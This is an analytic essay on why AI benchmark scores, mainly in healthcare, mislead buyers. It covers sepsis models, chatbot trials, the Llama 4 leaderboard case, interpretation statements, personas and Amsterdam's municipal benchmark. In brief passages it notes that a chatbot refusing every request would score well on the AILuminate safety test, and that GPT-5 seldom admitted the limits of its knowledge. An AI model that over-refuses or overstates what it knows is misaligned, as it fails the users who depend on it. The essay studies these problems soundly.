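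The 29.4% also needs careful reading, because the typical case required five actions and missing any one meant failing the case. A model with an 85% chance of completing each action would complete all five only 44% of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 5 did. Another language model played the patients, and a failed case doesn't mean that a real patient would have come to harm.

Still, the results show how a diagnosis score can mislead someone choosing between models. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but passed only 3.6% in full, while GPT-5.4 diagnosed 80.2% correctly and passed 23.4% in full. A clinic that wanted a system to interview patients would have picked the wrong one if it had ranked these two by diagnosis. When the models worked from a conversation instead of a written summary, DeepSeek-v4-pro's diagnostic accuracy fell by 34.5 points and GPT-5.4's rose by 12.9,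 so a buyer can't predict performance in use by subtracting a standard amount from a score.

### Advice that health workers liked

Some organisations judge a system by asking its users. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested how well users' approval matches other measures of quality. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and drafted care plans. A language model commented on each draft, and the health workers could then revise it. A doctor who hadn't seen either version independently examined the same patient, decided on the treatment, and later compared the draft and the revised plan without being told which was which. The study covered 660 visits in the first half of 2025.

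The health workers said that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. They also acted on its advice, changing prescriptions for 54% of patients and test orders for 33%. But only one of the 27 extra tests they ordered for anaemia was positive, and only one of the 15 extra tests for urinary tract infections. For malaria, they dropped 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. The model's advice for this last patient was to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test.

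The drop in unnecessary malaria tests is a benefit, but testing as a whole was no better targeted. The share of patients whose condition went untested hardly changed for any of the three illnesses. The doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones.

Human review did little to filter the advice. The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 58% of the suggestions that health workers followed. The workers reported errors by the model in only 0.5% of cases, though they had to write an explanation each time. In a survey at the end, more than half said the model sometimes made mistakes.

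Expert reviewers who worked only from the written notes were also more positive than the doctors on site. Two senior doctors from a teaching hospital compared the plans for 59 patients and found errors about 16 percentage points less often in the revised versions. The on-site doctors saw no significant difference for the same patients. Abaluck and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers knew more about long-term risks such as high blood pressure or the on-site doctors had a better idea of what each patient needed. The laboratory results are harder to dispute, but they cover only three conditions.

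Raman and colleagues say that the study by Abaluck and colleagues used health workers' opinions as a proxy for better decisions. That's a little unfair, because Abaluck and colleagues collected the other measures in case opinions were misleading. They also made sure that the advice never affected anyone's treatment. A clinic would make that mistake if it bought the system because 95% of its users' reports were favourable.

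### A different model on the leaderboard

The best-known recent case outside medicine is Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put the model in second place, but Meta had submitted a version customised for conversation that nobody could download. The released version came 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

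Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Readers who noticed these words still had no score for the model they could use, and many would have assumed that the two versions were much the same. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it changed its own rules. Meta knew about the difference from the start, but LMArena could only describe the model it had been given.

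A similar problem can arise even when nobody chooses a flattering version. All four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model had first adjusted it using data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues therefore can't say how well the model works without this adjustment, and a hospital that skips it would be using a version they didn't test.

### Five types of error

These cases involve five different mistakes, each of which depends on an assumption that the reader may not notice:

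| Error | What the reader assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong population | Our patients or customers are like those in the test | A cancer centre relies on the sepsis model's average score |
| Relative score read as absolute | A system that beats its rival is good enough | A hospital expects few false alarms because the second sepsis model beat the first |
| Noise read as difference | A higher score means a better model | A clinic chooses between two models that are 0.6 points apart |
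| Proxy read as outcome | What the test measures is what we want | A clinic takes health workers' approval as proof of better care |
| Tested version not the version sold | We will get the model that earned the score | A company picks Llama 4 Maverick for its leaderboard rank |

The example of noise comes from KlinikeBench, where Claude Opus 5 passed 98 of 333 cases (29.4%) and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 96 (28.8%). Each model attempted each case once, and the standard error of either score is about 2.5 percentage points, so the order could easily change with a new set of cases. None of the studies above describes a buyer who mistook a gap like this for a real difference. The mistake may well be common, but it would be hard to spot, because the buyer ends up with a model about as good as the alternative.

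One decision can involve several of these errors. A hospital that trusted the original sepsis score might have been wrong about whether the score applied to its patients and also about what it measured. These errors need different remedies. Testing the model on local records would fix the first, but if the hospital labelled those records with billing codes, it would repeat the second and get a falsely reassuring result.

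Raman and colleagues divide assumptions more broadly, into task assumptions and outcome assumptions. Task assumptions are about whether the test resembles the conversations people will have with the system, for example whether patients or doctors write the questions. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, such as whether users follow the advice and whether it helps them. Better benchmarks can deal with task assumptions, but checking outcome assumptions requires data on what people do, as a trial of medical chatbots with members of the public has also shown. A benchmark developer could warn readers about an outcome assumption but not tell them whether it holds.

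### Did a misread score cause the purchase?

These studies provide good evidence that scores can fail to carry over, but much less that misreading a score led someone to buy or deploy the wrong system. To show that, researchers would need to know that the buyer saw the score, drew a conclusion it didn't support, and would otherwise have decided differently.

The radiology study comes closest to recording the reasoning. High scores helped the tools get the managers' attention, but the department ran pilots before adopting anything and had other reasons for continuing with three of the five tools. Only one of the five was a vendor's product, and the rest came from research groups or were open source.

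Hospitals deployed the sepsis model, whose advertised score was a poor guide to how well it worked as an early warning. But the validation studies compare predictions with patient records and don't examine why hospitals chose the model. It came as part of Epic's record system, so some hospitals may have switched it on because it was convenient. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals often introduce such tools without testing them locally, which could mean that they trusted the developer's score or that they never looked at it. Their study wasn't designed to measure effects on deaths or other outcomes, so it can't show whether choosing the model harmed patients.

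Outside medicine, it's hard to find a documented purchase from 2025 or 2026 that depended on a misread score. The Llama 4 case shows that a leaderboard rank could mislead customers, but not how many chose the model because of it. The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised accuracy figures to hospitals, is closer to an actual sale, but it concerned the company's claims and not how buyers interpreted them.

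Few such purchases have been traced, but they may not be rare, because organisations seldom publish their reasons for choosing a product and have little incentive to publicise a bad choice. But surprising failures attract more attention than accurate scores, so the published cases probably exaggerate how often scores are misleading. For example, the developer's AUC for Epic's second model was about right, and that model got far less press than the first.

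## What should benchmark developers say about interpreting results, and why should they be the ones to say it?

Epic's first score for its sepsis model gave credit for alerts that came after doctors had started treatment. A short note could have warned hospitals about this, and Epic was in the best position to write it because it had chosen the definition behind the score. Benchmark developers should arguably explain their scores for a similar reason, although they can't know everything about how people will use them. A randomised trial of medical chatbots illustrates that developers can explain some things about a score but only readers can check others.

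### A score of 95%

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem. They prepared ten short scenarios about common conditions, including pneumonia, gallstones and hay fever. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider. The researchers combined these lists into an answer key.

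They gave the full text of each scenario to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On average, the models named at least one condition from the key in 94.9% of their answers and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Guessing would get the course of action right 20% of the time.

Then 1,298 UK adults read the scenarios and answered the same questions as if they had the symptoms at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of the models or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website. People with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but had significantly higher odds of naming a relevant condition (1.76 times as high).

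Part of the problem was that people left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only some of the necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other the correct advice to seek emergency care.

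The participants in this experiment acted out written scenarios, without the worry of a real illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher on their own, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would do better too.

### Why the developer should explain the score

Readers can't tell from "95%" how the answers were marked. A model got credit if any condition it suggested matched any condition on the combined list from four doctors. A stricter rule, such as requiring the most likely condition first, might have produced a much lower score. Readers also can't tell from the score that the doctors rewrote the scenarios until the right course of action was unambiguous, which removed the kind of case that doctors disagree about. The test's developers know all this because they made the decisions.

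Even specialists can get such details wrong when they didn't run the study themselves. Raman and colleagues' analysis of the trial describes the measured outcome as the rate at which a model selects the correct diagnosis or treatment. But the models were asked to name relevant conditions and say where to seek care, not to recommend treatment. A hospital manager who has only a sales brochure is likely to make worse mistakes.

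A developer can also explain a score in less time than its readers would collectively spend investigating it. If 200 organisations come across the chatbot score and each needs two hours with the research paper to understand it, they would spend 400 hours in total, compared with perhaps a day for the developer. Many small organisations would have nobody who could understand the paper.

Writing the statement early may improve the benchmark itself, even if nobody reads the statement. Liu and colleagues argue that developers who haven't settled on an intended use tend to make whatever design choices are convenient or common, and can end up with a benchmark that serves no particular purpose.

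In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) list 46 criteria for a good benchmark, one of which is an explanation of how to interpret its scores. They argue that this explanation prevents misuse and helps users judge whether the benchmark suits their application. The criteria come from a literature review and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and model users. Reuel and Hardy also led the interview study behind the best-known version of this advice, so the two papers' agreement isn't independent support for it. *BetterBench* also didn't test whether explanations prevent misuse.

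### Objections to making it the developer's job

Developers can't foresee every use of a benchmark. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, explicitly left it to users to decide how to interpret and use the results. They expected practitioners to pick the tests and metrics relevant to their own work. This is reasonable for a general-purpose benchmark, but a developer can describe a test's limits without listing every use. For example, the developer of the chatbot test could state, without anticipating a symptom checker in a pharmacy, that no member of the public took part in producing the 95%.

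Readers may ignore the statement, as many probably did with Meta's note about the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. How often people read and act on such warnings is an empirical question. Even a warning that most buyers ignore could help a journalist or competitor challenge an exaggerated advertisement.

Perhaps the buyer should be responsible for interpreting the results, since only the buyer knows who will use the system and what happens if it fails. Under *The Standards*, users already have to justify any interpretation that the developer didn't propose. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for auditing benchmarks, takes this further by giving practitioners access to the test items and marking rubrics, so they don't have to rely on someone else's summary.

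Reading the items is a good check, but it has limits. Someone who read all ten scenarios would see that they were complete and clearly written, but wouldn't learn how often people leave out symptoms when they describe an illness themselves. The buyer also can't compare a test with a particular clinic unless the developer has described how the test worked. This suggests that the developer should describe the test and the buyer should describe the setting.

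Developers also aren't neutral. They usually want people to use their benchmarks, and some work for companies that sell models. Li and colleagues interviewed developers of safety benchmarks. One thought that companies often create and publicise such benchmarks for public relations, and another worried that the benchmarks give model developers a false sense of safety. A developer with something to sell could write an interpretation statement that makes a weak test sound conclusive. Developers should therefore fill the statement with facts that outsiders can check, rather than omit it.

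Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that practitioners already know the assumptions behind a benchmark. They point out that people who know that patients write differently from doctors may still not know whether this matters more than the difference between a single question and a conversation. That's true, but practitioners can't learn this from a written list of assumptions either, so someone has to measure how much each assumption matters.

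Documentation also takes time. Liu and colleagues warn that thorough documentation and the experiments to support it could be expensive enough to discourage people from building benchmarks, and that developers might treat the paper's framework as a checklist. A short statement would take less work but would leave readers with more to find out for themselves.

### Should developers name uses or only state facts?

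Liu and colleagues want developers to name the intended uses. In their framework, Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design (ECBD), developers start by specifying what they will test, who will use the results, and how those people should interpret and use them. They then work through five parts of the design:

- the capabilities they want to measure
- the pool of test items that could provide evidence of those capabilities
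- the instructions, examples or extra training that each model receives
- the selection of items for the final test
- the marking of answers and the way marks combine into a score.

For each part, developers describe their choice, justify it and provide evidence that it works. The accompanying worksheet has 20 questions.

Suppose the chatbot test is meant to help a health service decide whether to offer a chatbot to the public. The test would then need to measure, among other things, whether the chatbot asks about missing symptoms and explains advice clearly. Ten scenarios that each describe all the symptoms in one prompt provide no evidence of either, so the developer would discover the problem before running any models. The same ten scenarios might be acceptable for comparing what models know about common conditions.

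When Liu and colleagues applied the worksheet to HELM and two other language benchmarks, they found little description of the intended users or of how they should interpret the results. HELM's developers also reused a set of yes/no questions to measure social bias, among other things, without explaining why those questions were suitable. Liu and colleagues looked only at the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they may have missed explanations on websites or in code repositories.

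Raman and colleagues ask developers for less. Their template, called a BenchmarkCard, consists of factual questions about the test, which a developer should be able to answer without anticipating any particular use. Each reader then adds a column on whether the assumptions hold in their own setting. (An unrelated template is also called *BenchmarkCards*.) Raman and colleagues filled in a card for the chatbot trial themselves. The version below uses their six questions, with answers that follow the original trial more closely:

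| Question | Developer's answer | Does it hold for a public chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use case? | Comparing how well models name relevant conditions and choose a course of action | No. The health service wants to know whether patients will benefit |
| Who created the examples? | Three doctors revised the scenarios, and four others supplied the list of conditions | No. Patients will describe their own symptoms |
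| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes, along with some irrelevant details | Partly. Patients may leave out or misreport symptoms |
| Are they single questions or conversations? | Single questions | No. Patients will exchange several messages with the chatbot |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No. The patient decides |
| What outcome does the test measure? | Whether the model names any condition on the list, and whether it picks the agreed course of action | No. The outcome depends on what the patient does |

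The division of labour makes sense because each side answers questions about what it knows. Outsiders can also check a factual statement, such as that a test consists of single questions, more easily than a claim that the test is suitable for hospitals.

But developers can't avoid the question of use entirely. The first question on the card is about the intended use case, but Raman and colleagues' answer for the trial describes what the test measures instead of what anyone would use it for. The six questions also leave out chance levels, uncertainty and known errors. The biggest weakness may be that readers have to recognise which mismatches matter. A procurement officer who learns that a test used single questions may see no reason to worry. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the cards or shown how they affect deployment.

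*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's method to machine learning, suggests a way to combine the two approaches. The developer states a conclusion and the conditions under which it follows from the score, then narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. For the chatbot test, the developer could write that a high score predicts good results for patients only if they provide complete information and can pick out the correct suggestions. The developer can write this without foreseeing every use, and the procurement officer can check both conditions. In the trial, neither condition held reliably.

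### Where the other 61 points went

Raman and colleagues used the chatbot trial to estimate how much each assumption contributed to the gap between 95% and 34%. Task assumptions are about whether the test resembles real conversations, and researchers can check them by comparing the benchmark's prompts and responses with those from real use. This comparison can't settle outcome assumptions, which are about what happens after the conversation.

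Their formula adds up the contributions:

R_D(f) − R_B(f) = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γₙ

Here f is the model, R_B is its loss on the benchmark and R_D is its loss in deployment. A loss measures how badly a model does, so higher is worse. Each Γ (gamma) is the part of the gap between the two losses that comes from one assumption. If the loss is the error rate, it rises from 5% on the benchmark to 66% in deployment, so the Γs have to add up to 61 percentage points.

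To find them, Raman and colleagues dropped one assumption at a time:

| What produced the answer | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a doctor-written scenario | 95% | |
| The model, from a single message by a participant | 83% | 12 points |
| The model, in a full conversation with a participant | 64% | 19 points |
| The participant, after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

The first two drops come from task assumptions and total 31 points. The last comes from outcome assumptions.

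How much each assumption contributes depends on the order of the steps, because one assumption can change how much another matters. Suppose Raman and colleagues had introduced conversation first, with participants who passed on everything in the doctors' descriptions, and accuracy had fallen only to 90%. Conversation would then account for 5 points instead of 19. Moving to the participants' own descriptions would lower accuracy to the same 64%, accounting for 26 points instead of 12. A conversation may do little harm when the model gets all the information at once, and much more when symptoms emerge gradually.

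Raman and colleagues note that the two task assumptions total 31 points whichever comes first, but this is true only if the outcome step comes last. If people had read the model's answers to the doctors' complete descriptions and then given their own conclusions, and 75% of those conclusions had been right, outcome assumptions would account for 20 points and task assumptions for 41. The finding that each type of assumption explains about half the gap therefore depends partly on the chosen order.

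The researchers describe the method as approximate and use it to decide which assumptions to test first, which is sensible. They suggest that an assumption is robustly important if its contribution is large in several different orders, but they report only one order for this trial.

The 95% and 34% closely match the original trial, but the 83% and 64% come from a new analysis by Raman and colleagues. The article by Bean and colleagues doesn't give the 83%. It reports that a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, an average of about 69%. Using 69% instead of 64% would attribute about 26 points to task assumptions and 35 to outcome assumptions. Raman and colleagues also write that people with a chatbot did no better than people without one, which understates the result for identifying conditions, where people with a chatbot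 did worse.

A better benchmark could reduce the part of the gap that comes from task assumptions. In the multi-turn diagnostic conversations of *MTDiag* (2026), for example, a model trained on real ChatGPT users' messages plays the patient and produces the vague, incomplete descriptions that people tend to write. Simulation may not be enough, though. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of the participants, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their results were also unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. *MTDiag* uses a different kind of simulator that may be more realistic, but only a comparison with real users could establish that.

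A benchmark made up only of prompts and model responses cannot account for the last 30 points, because it contains no information about what people do with the advice. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, attributes all 30 to whether patients follow the model's advice. Its example is a patient who dismisses a correct diagnosis of appendicitis.

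The trial data suggest that many participants may have been willing to follow the models' advice but unable to tell which part of it was correct. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were on the doctors' list. The conditions that participants listed were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

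Some of the drop may also come from how answers were scored. A model got credit if any of its suggestions was relevant, while participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average and so had fewer chances to match the answer key. A chatbot that gave clearer advice might reduce the last 30 points considerably, but researchers would have to test it with real users to find out.

### What a good statement contains

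An interpretation statement should cover seven things, most of which appear among the criteria in *BetterBench*:

- What the test measures and how the marking works. For the chatbot test, this includes the rule that one matching condition is enough.
- Which conclusions the score supports and which it doesn't. Reuel and colleagues give a benchmark full marks only if its developers describe both. The unsupported conclusions are probably more useful to buyers, since advertisements already supply plenty of positive ones. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) makes the related point that a score is no evidence about parts of the work that nobody checked. In the chatbot test, nobody marked whether the models' explanations were easy to understand.
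- The population and setting. The five courses of action correspond to services in the UK health system, so a score may not apply in a country where people seek care differently.
- Human and chance results. A score of 56.3% for the course of action looks poor until readers learn that guessing gets 20% and that members of the public got about 43%. The developer should also explain whether the human score comes from experts or ordinary people.
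- Uncertainty. Each model gave 600 answers to each question, which sounds like a lot, but they covered only ten scenarios. Adding one more scenario that GPT-4o always got wrong would lower its score for conditions from 94.7% to about 86%.
- Known flaws, including anything the developer hasn't checked. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that developers who haven't assessed how well their marking works should admit it instead of letting readers assume that it is valid. Bean and colleagues did check the software that matched participants' answers to the key. It made four errors in a sample of 200.
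- Conditions for retirement, meaning when people should stop using the benchmark.

Developers often give little attention to when a benchmark should be retired. Software libraries have version numbers and notices that warn users when a version is out of date, but Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks have no comparable system. Only one of the five developers they interviewed regularly updated a benchmark. He estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset because he expected models to be trained on its prompts soon after publication. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could update or retire a benchmark when scores are too high to separate models, when the concept it measures has changed meaning, or when there is evidence that the test no longer resembles real use.

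The chatbot test already has two of these problems. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of its answers, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The researchers wrote new scenarios so that the models couldn't have seen them in training, but have since published the full texts, so newer models may have learned from them.

### A model statement

A statement for the chatbot test could fit on half a page. The figures in this invented example come from the trial, except for the retirement rules:

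> This test measures whether a language model can name a relevant medical condition and choose a suitable course of action, given a complete description of a patient. It has ten scenarios about common conditions, in English, with five courses of action based on UK health services. A model gets credit for a condition if any of its suggestions is on a list compiled by four doctors. You can use the scores to compare models on these two tasks, but they don't show that a chatbot is safe or helpful for patients. In our trial, models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and did worse than people who used other sources. Guessing gets 20% of the courses of action right, and members of the public got about 43%. We have no score for doctors who did not help to write the answers. With only ten scenarios, small differences between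 models may not hold for other conditions. We have published the scenarios, so newer models may have been trained on them. We will stop reporting the score for conditions when three models exceed 98%, and we will review the whole test every January.

The most useful sentences compare models working alone with people using them, and they required a trial with 1,298 participants. Few benchmark developers will have evidence like this. Those who don't could honestly write, "We have not tested whether people who use these models make better decisions." A buyer who reads that will know that they can't tell from the score whether the chatbot will help patients.

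## How do user personas, use cases and domain experts shape a benchmark?

Hardy and colleagues advise designing benchmarks around user personas and use cases and involving domain experts, because an interpretation statement can't fix a gap in the test itself. A hospital might learn from such a statement that no patients took part in a chatbot test, but developers who had a hospital buyer in mind from the start might have built a different test. Several projects have since done some or all of what Hardy and colleagues advise, but none compared the result with a benchmark designed in the usual way.

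*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines a persona as "a detailed, semi-fictional representation of a user" and a use case as a set of interactions between a person and a model to achieve a goal. "User" can mean the person who talks to the AI system, such as a patient, or the person who reads the score, such as a hospital manager. Developers should base the prompts on how patients write, and the metric and report on the decision the manager has to make.

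### One benchmark, designed twice

When patients leave hospital, a nurse gives them written instructions about medicines, warning signs and appointments. Suppose a university group wants to test how well language models write these instructions from doctors' notes.

The group first designs the benchmark for Lena, a doctoral student with a new method for training models to summarise. She wants to know whether her method beats the old one. She runs the test several times a week and has no clinical staff to help her. The group then starts again for Martin, the head of nursing at a 300-bed hospital, who has to decide whether nurses may use a model to draft the letters. He has one afternoon to read the results, and he is responsible if a patient goes home with the wrong dose.

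| Design choice | For Lena, the researcher | For Martin, the hospital buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 complete, anonymised notes from a public dataset | 200 recent notes from several wards, with gaps and contradictions left in |
| Prompts | One carefully worded prompt for every model | Requests that nurses have typed, including follow-up messages |
| Metric | Average share of the required facts that the model gets right | Share of letters with a dangerous error, before and after a nurse checks them |
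| Results | Scores with confidence intervals, results for each note, and the code | Errors per 100 letters, beside the figure for letters that nurses write now |

Lena needs notes that anyone can download, so other researchers can repeat her work. Martin's nurses deal with abbreviations, missing dates and lists of medicines that contradict each other. If the test leaves these out, he learns nothing about the letters most likely to go wrong.

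The prompts differ for a similar reason. Lena wants every model to receive the same prompt, because otherwise she couldn't tell whether a better result came from the model or the prompt. A nurse at the end of a shift, though, might type "discharge letter for this pt, plain English" and then ask for changes. The group would have to collect such requests from nurses, as researchers probably wouldn't think of them.

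The choice of metric alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose each of the 200 notes contains ten facts that the patient needs, or 2,000 in total. Model A gets 1,880 of them right (94%) and Model B gets 1,820 (91%), so Lena ranks A higher. But 24 of A's letters (12%) give the wrong dose of a medicine, compared with six of B's (3%), so Martin would prefer B. Most of B's other mistakes are omissions, such as leaving out a clinic's phone number.

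Martin also needs to know how often nurses get a dose wrong in the letters they write now. If it happens in only 1% of letters, even B would make things worse unless the nurses caught most of its errors. And 200 letters is a small sample for measuring rare mistakes, since six errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

Martin's version would suit Lena badly because she would need nurses every time she ran it, and differences between nurses could hide a small improvement in her method. Personas can also be wrong. If the group invents Martin without talking to anyone in his job, it may never find out that a fifth of his patients need letters in Polish.

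### Personas in a safety benchmark

Version 0.5 of the safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, used personas to represent the people who talk to a chatbot. The April 2024 version had a single use case, in which an adult in Western Europe or North America chats in English with a general-purpose assistant. Vidgen and colleagues wrote prompts for three personas: a typical adult, an adult with malicious intentions, and an adult at risk of suicide or self-harm. The last two were unsophisticated, so they asked direct questions and didn't try to trick the model. Vidgen and colleagues based the personas on earlier research, their own expertise and interviews with experts. They acknowledged that few people are only vulnerable or only malicious.

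Naming a use case made it easier to state the limits of a result. Vidgen and colleagues warned that a good score doesn't automatically extend to financial advice, education, therapy or customer service. They also warned against using version 0.5 to judge whether a system is safe, and they withheld the names of the models they tested. Withholding the names probably prevented more misuse than the warning alone would have, because buyers couldn't choose a model from an anonymous table.

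*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers nevertheless found problems with version 0.5 that could give people a false sense of safety, and that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for the next version. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting benchmark, whose official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime and privacy. The benchmark now has two personas, both malicious or vulnerable. The "naive" one asks for harmful material directly, while the "knowledgeable" one knows a little about AI safety and might claim to be a safety researcher.

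The benchmark divides its prompts evenly between the two personas, which affects the score. Suppose a chatbot responds unacceptably to 2% of naive prompts and 10% of knowledgeable ones. Its rate on the benchmark would be 6%. If 95% of the harmful requests a company receives are naive, the chatbot's rate at that company would be about 2.4%. At a company whose users like to test the limits, the rate could be higher than 6%.

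Because neither persona is an ordinary customer with a harmless question, a buyer can't use this test to learn how often a chatbot refuses reasonable requests. A system that refused everything would presumably score very well.

Ghosh and colleagues also considered who would read the results. Non-experts get one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, and experts can look at each hazard separately. This serves both audiences with the same data, but the grade is easy to misread. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, graders check only whether the response includes a disclaimer or a refusal, and they are told to ignore accuracy. A chatbot could give wrong medical advice with a disclaimer and still pass. The developers state that people should interpret results only as measurements for specific hazards and use cases, but a hospital manager who sees "Excellent" might easily assume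 the medical answers were correct.

### Amsterdam asks its officials

For the project described in *From Values to Benchmarks*, the City of Amsterdam started by consulting the people who would read the results. It set up an advisory board of nine employees, including AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer. In March 2025, seven of the nine rated ten values from 1 to 5 in a questionnaire. Six gave inclusion the top rating, and five gave it to factuality. Cost averaged 3.7, and knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data came last.

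The board then met to discuss what each value meant. Members said they could accept a model that failed to answer a question if it was honest about its limits. Honesty hadn't been on the questionnaire, so the team added it as a separate dimension and built a test for it with 530 Dutch prompts that a model can't or shouldn't simply answer. One is about the first female prime minister of the Netherlands, a country that had never had one. The Swiss model Apertus 70B named Dries van Agt, a man, and corrected itself only later in its answer, which the team counted as dishonest.

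The new dimension changed how the models compared. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, but acknowledged its limits on only 14% of the honesty prompts. GPT-4o was almost as factual, at 0.73, and acknowledged its limits on 43%. The paper describes GPT-5 as the least honest model tested, although four smaller models in its results table scored lower. The team turned the models' reasoning modes off or down as far as possible, so GPT-5 might do better in normal use.

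The team interviewed 18 other people across the city, from data scientists to managers. The interviewees found existing leaderboards confusing and raw scores impossible to interpret. Even technical staff didn't know what tests such as MMLU measured, and nobody could easily connect a score with their own work. Depending on the project, engineers, product owners or policymakers might be involved in choosing a model, and some teams wanted more guidance from politicians on sensitive projects.

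In a survey, 429 users of the city's internal chatbot had different priorities from the board. They cared most about quality and factuality, and much less about sustainability and inclusion. The team suggests that these users may not yet be aware of the wider risks. The board's priorities may also have reflected its membership, which included officers responsible for inclusion and sustainability. Either way, the city includes more than one persona. The team mostly followed the board and used the survey to check that nothing important was missing, but recommends giving end users more weight in future.

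The final framework covers energy use, social bias, factuality, honesty, openness about training data, and cost. It also tests two use cases that officials had named, simplifying texts for citizens and summarising documents. The simplification test fits officials' work well because it includes 1,311 pairs of sentences from the city's own communications, and the prompt contains the city's guidelines on plain language. The summarisation test is a much poorer fit. The team couldn't find good Dutch material, so it used machine translations of English news articles, and a model that summarises news well may struggle with a planning report.

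### What a rating from 1 to 5 gains and loses

The team tested 31 models and converted most of the quality scores into ratings from 1 to 5, so officials no longer have to know what MMLU is and can see a model's strengths and weaknesses side by side. The ratings also discourage people from choosing a model because of a tiny lead. Unlike a ranking, they can show when even the best models aren't very good, as with honesty, where no model got more than 3.

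But the ratings hide some large differences and exaggerate some small ones. For simplification, 27 of the 31 models got a 4, although their underlying scores ranged from about 38 to 44, so the rating hardly helps anyone choose between them. For factuality, Mistral Small scored 0.70 and got a 3, while Mistral Large 3 scored 0.71 and got a 4. Each of the three factuality tests has only about 100 questions, so a gap of 0.01 could easily be chance. Gemma 3 12B scored only 0.61 and got the same rating as Mistral Small.

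A single rating can also hide a specific weakness. GPT-4o's honesty rating of 3 combines results from five types of prompt. The model spotted false premises 70% of the time, but when a question required narrow expertise that it lacked, it admitted this only 4% of the time. No model scored above 12% on these questions. An office that wants answers about specialised local rules would need to know this.

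The thresholds have no demonstrated link to the quality of office work, so a factuality rating of 4 doesn't mean that a model is accurate enough for letters to citizens. The team recommends using the overview to draw up a shortlist, then testing the models on the actual task and applying expert judgement. It also warns that readers could draw oversimplified conclusions from the ratings.

The advisory board checked the overview before publication, but the paper reports no test of how the overview affects people's choices. The team could have tested this by showing some officials the ratings and others the raw scores, then comparing which models they picked. Officials had said that raw scores would push them towards the top model, but with ratings they might just add up the points.

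### Health questions that few people would ask

Many people now ask language models about data from their watches, glucose monitors and food diaries. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) reviews eight benchmarks for this use case, comparing 53,587 test questions with research on how people track their health.

Of the 27,801 benchmark questions that the researchers categorised, 99.5% were about analysing data that someone had already collected, such as yesterday's step count. Fewer than 0.1% were about setting up tracking, and 0.2% were about whether the data were reliable. Yet people have trouble deciding what to track, and they often stop tracking and later restart.

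Some questions were also unrealistic. They contained terms such as "std", for standard deviation, where most people would talk about how much something fluctuates. One was about how many days the user had slept for 519 minutes or less "today". All the benchmarks that other researchers could reuse had single-turn tests, so a model had no chance to ask what a vague question meant.

These percentages are approximate. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar used a language model to sort the questions, and it was right about 90% of the time in their checks, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about categories as small as 0.1%. Developers had also generated many questions by filling in templates, so a few large benchmarks dominate the count. The count leaves out two of the eight benchmarks because their full datasets weren't public. Still, the gaps also appear if you count benchmarks instead of questions. Only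 one of the eight covered changes in medication use, a topic that matters a great deal to people with chronic conditions.

Only two benchmarks had developers who consulted end users directly, and consultation didn't guarantee a realistic test. CGM Speak's developers interviewed users for their benchmark about glucose data, but still labelled questions that needed clarification as "unanswerable". They may have learned what people want to know without changing how the test worked.

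### What domain experts do

Users can explain what they need, but they may not be able to tell whether an answer about their glucose levels is correct. Domain experts can help with this and with several other parts of a benchmark.

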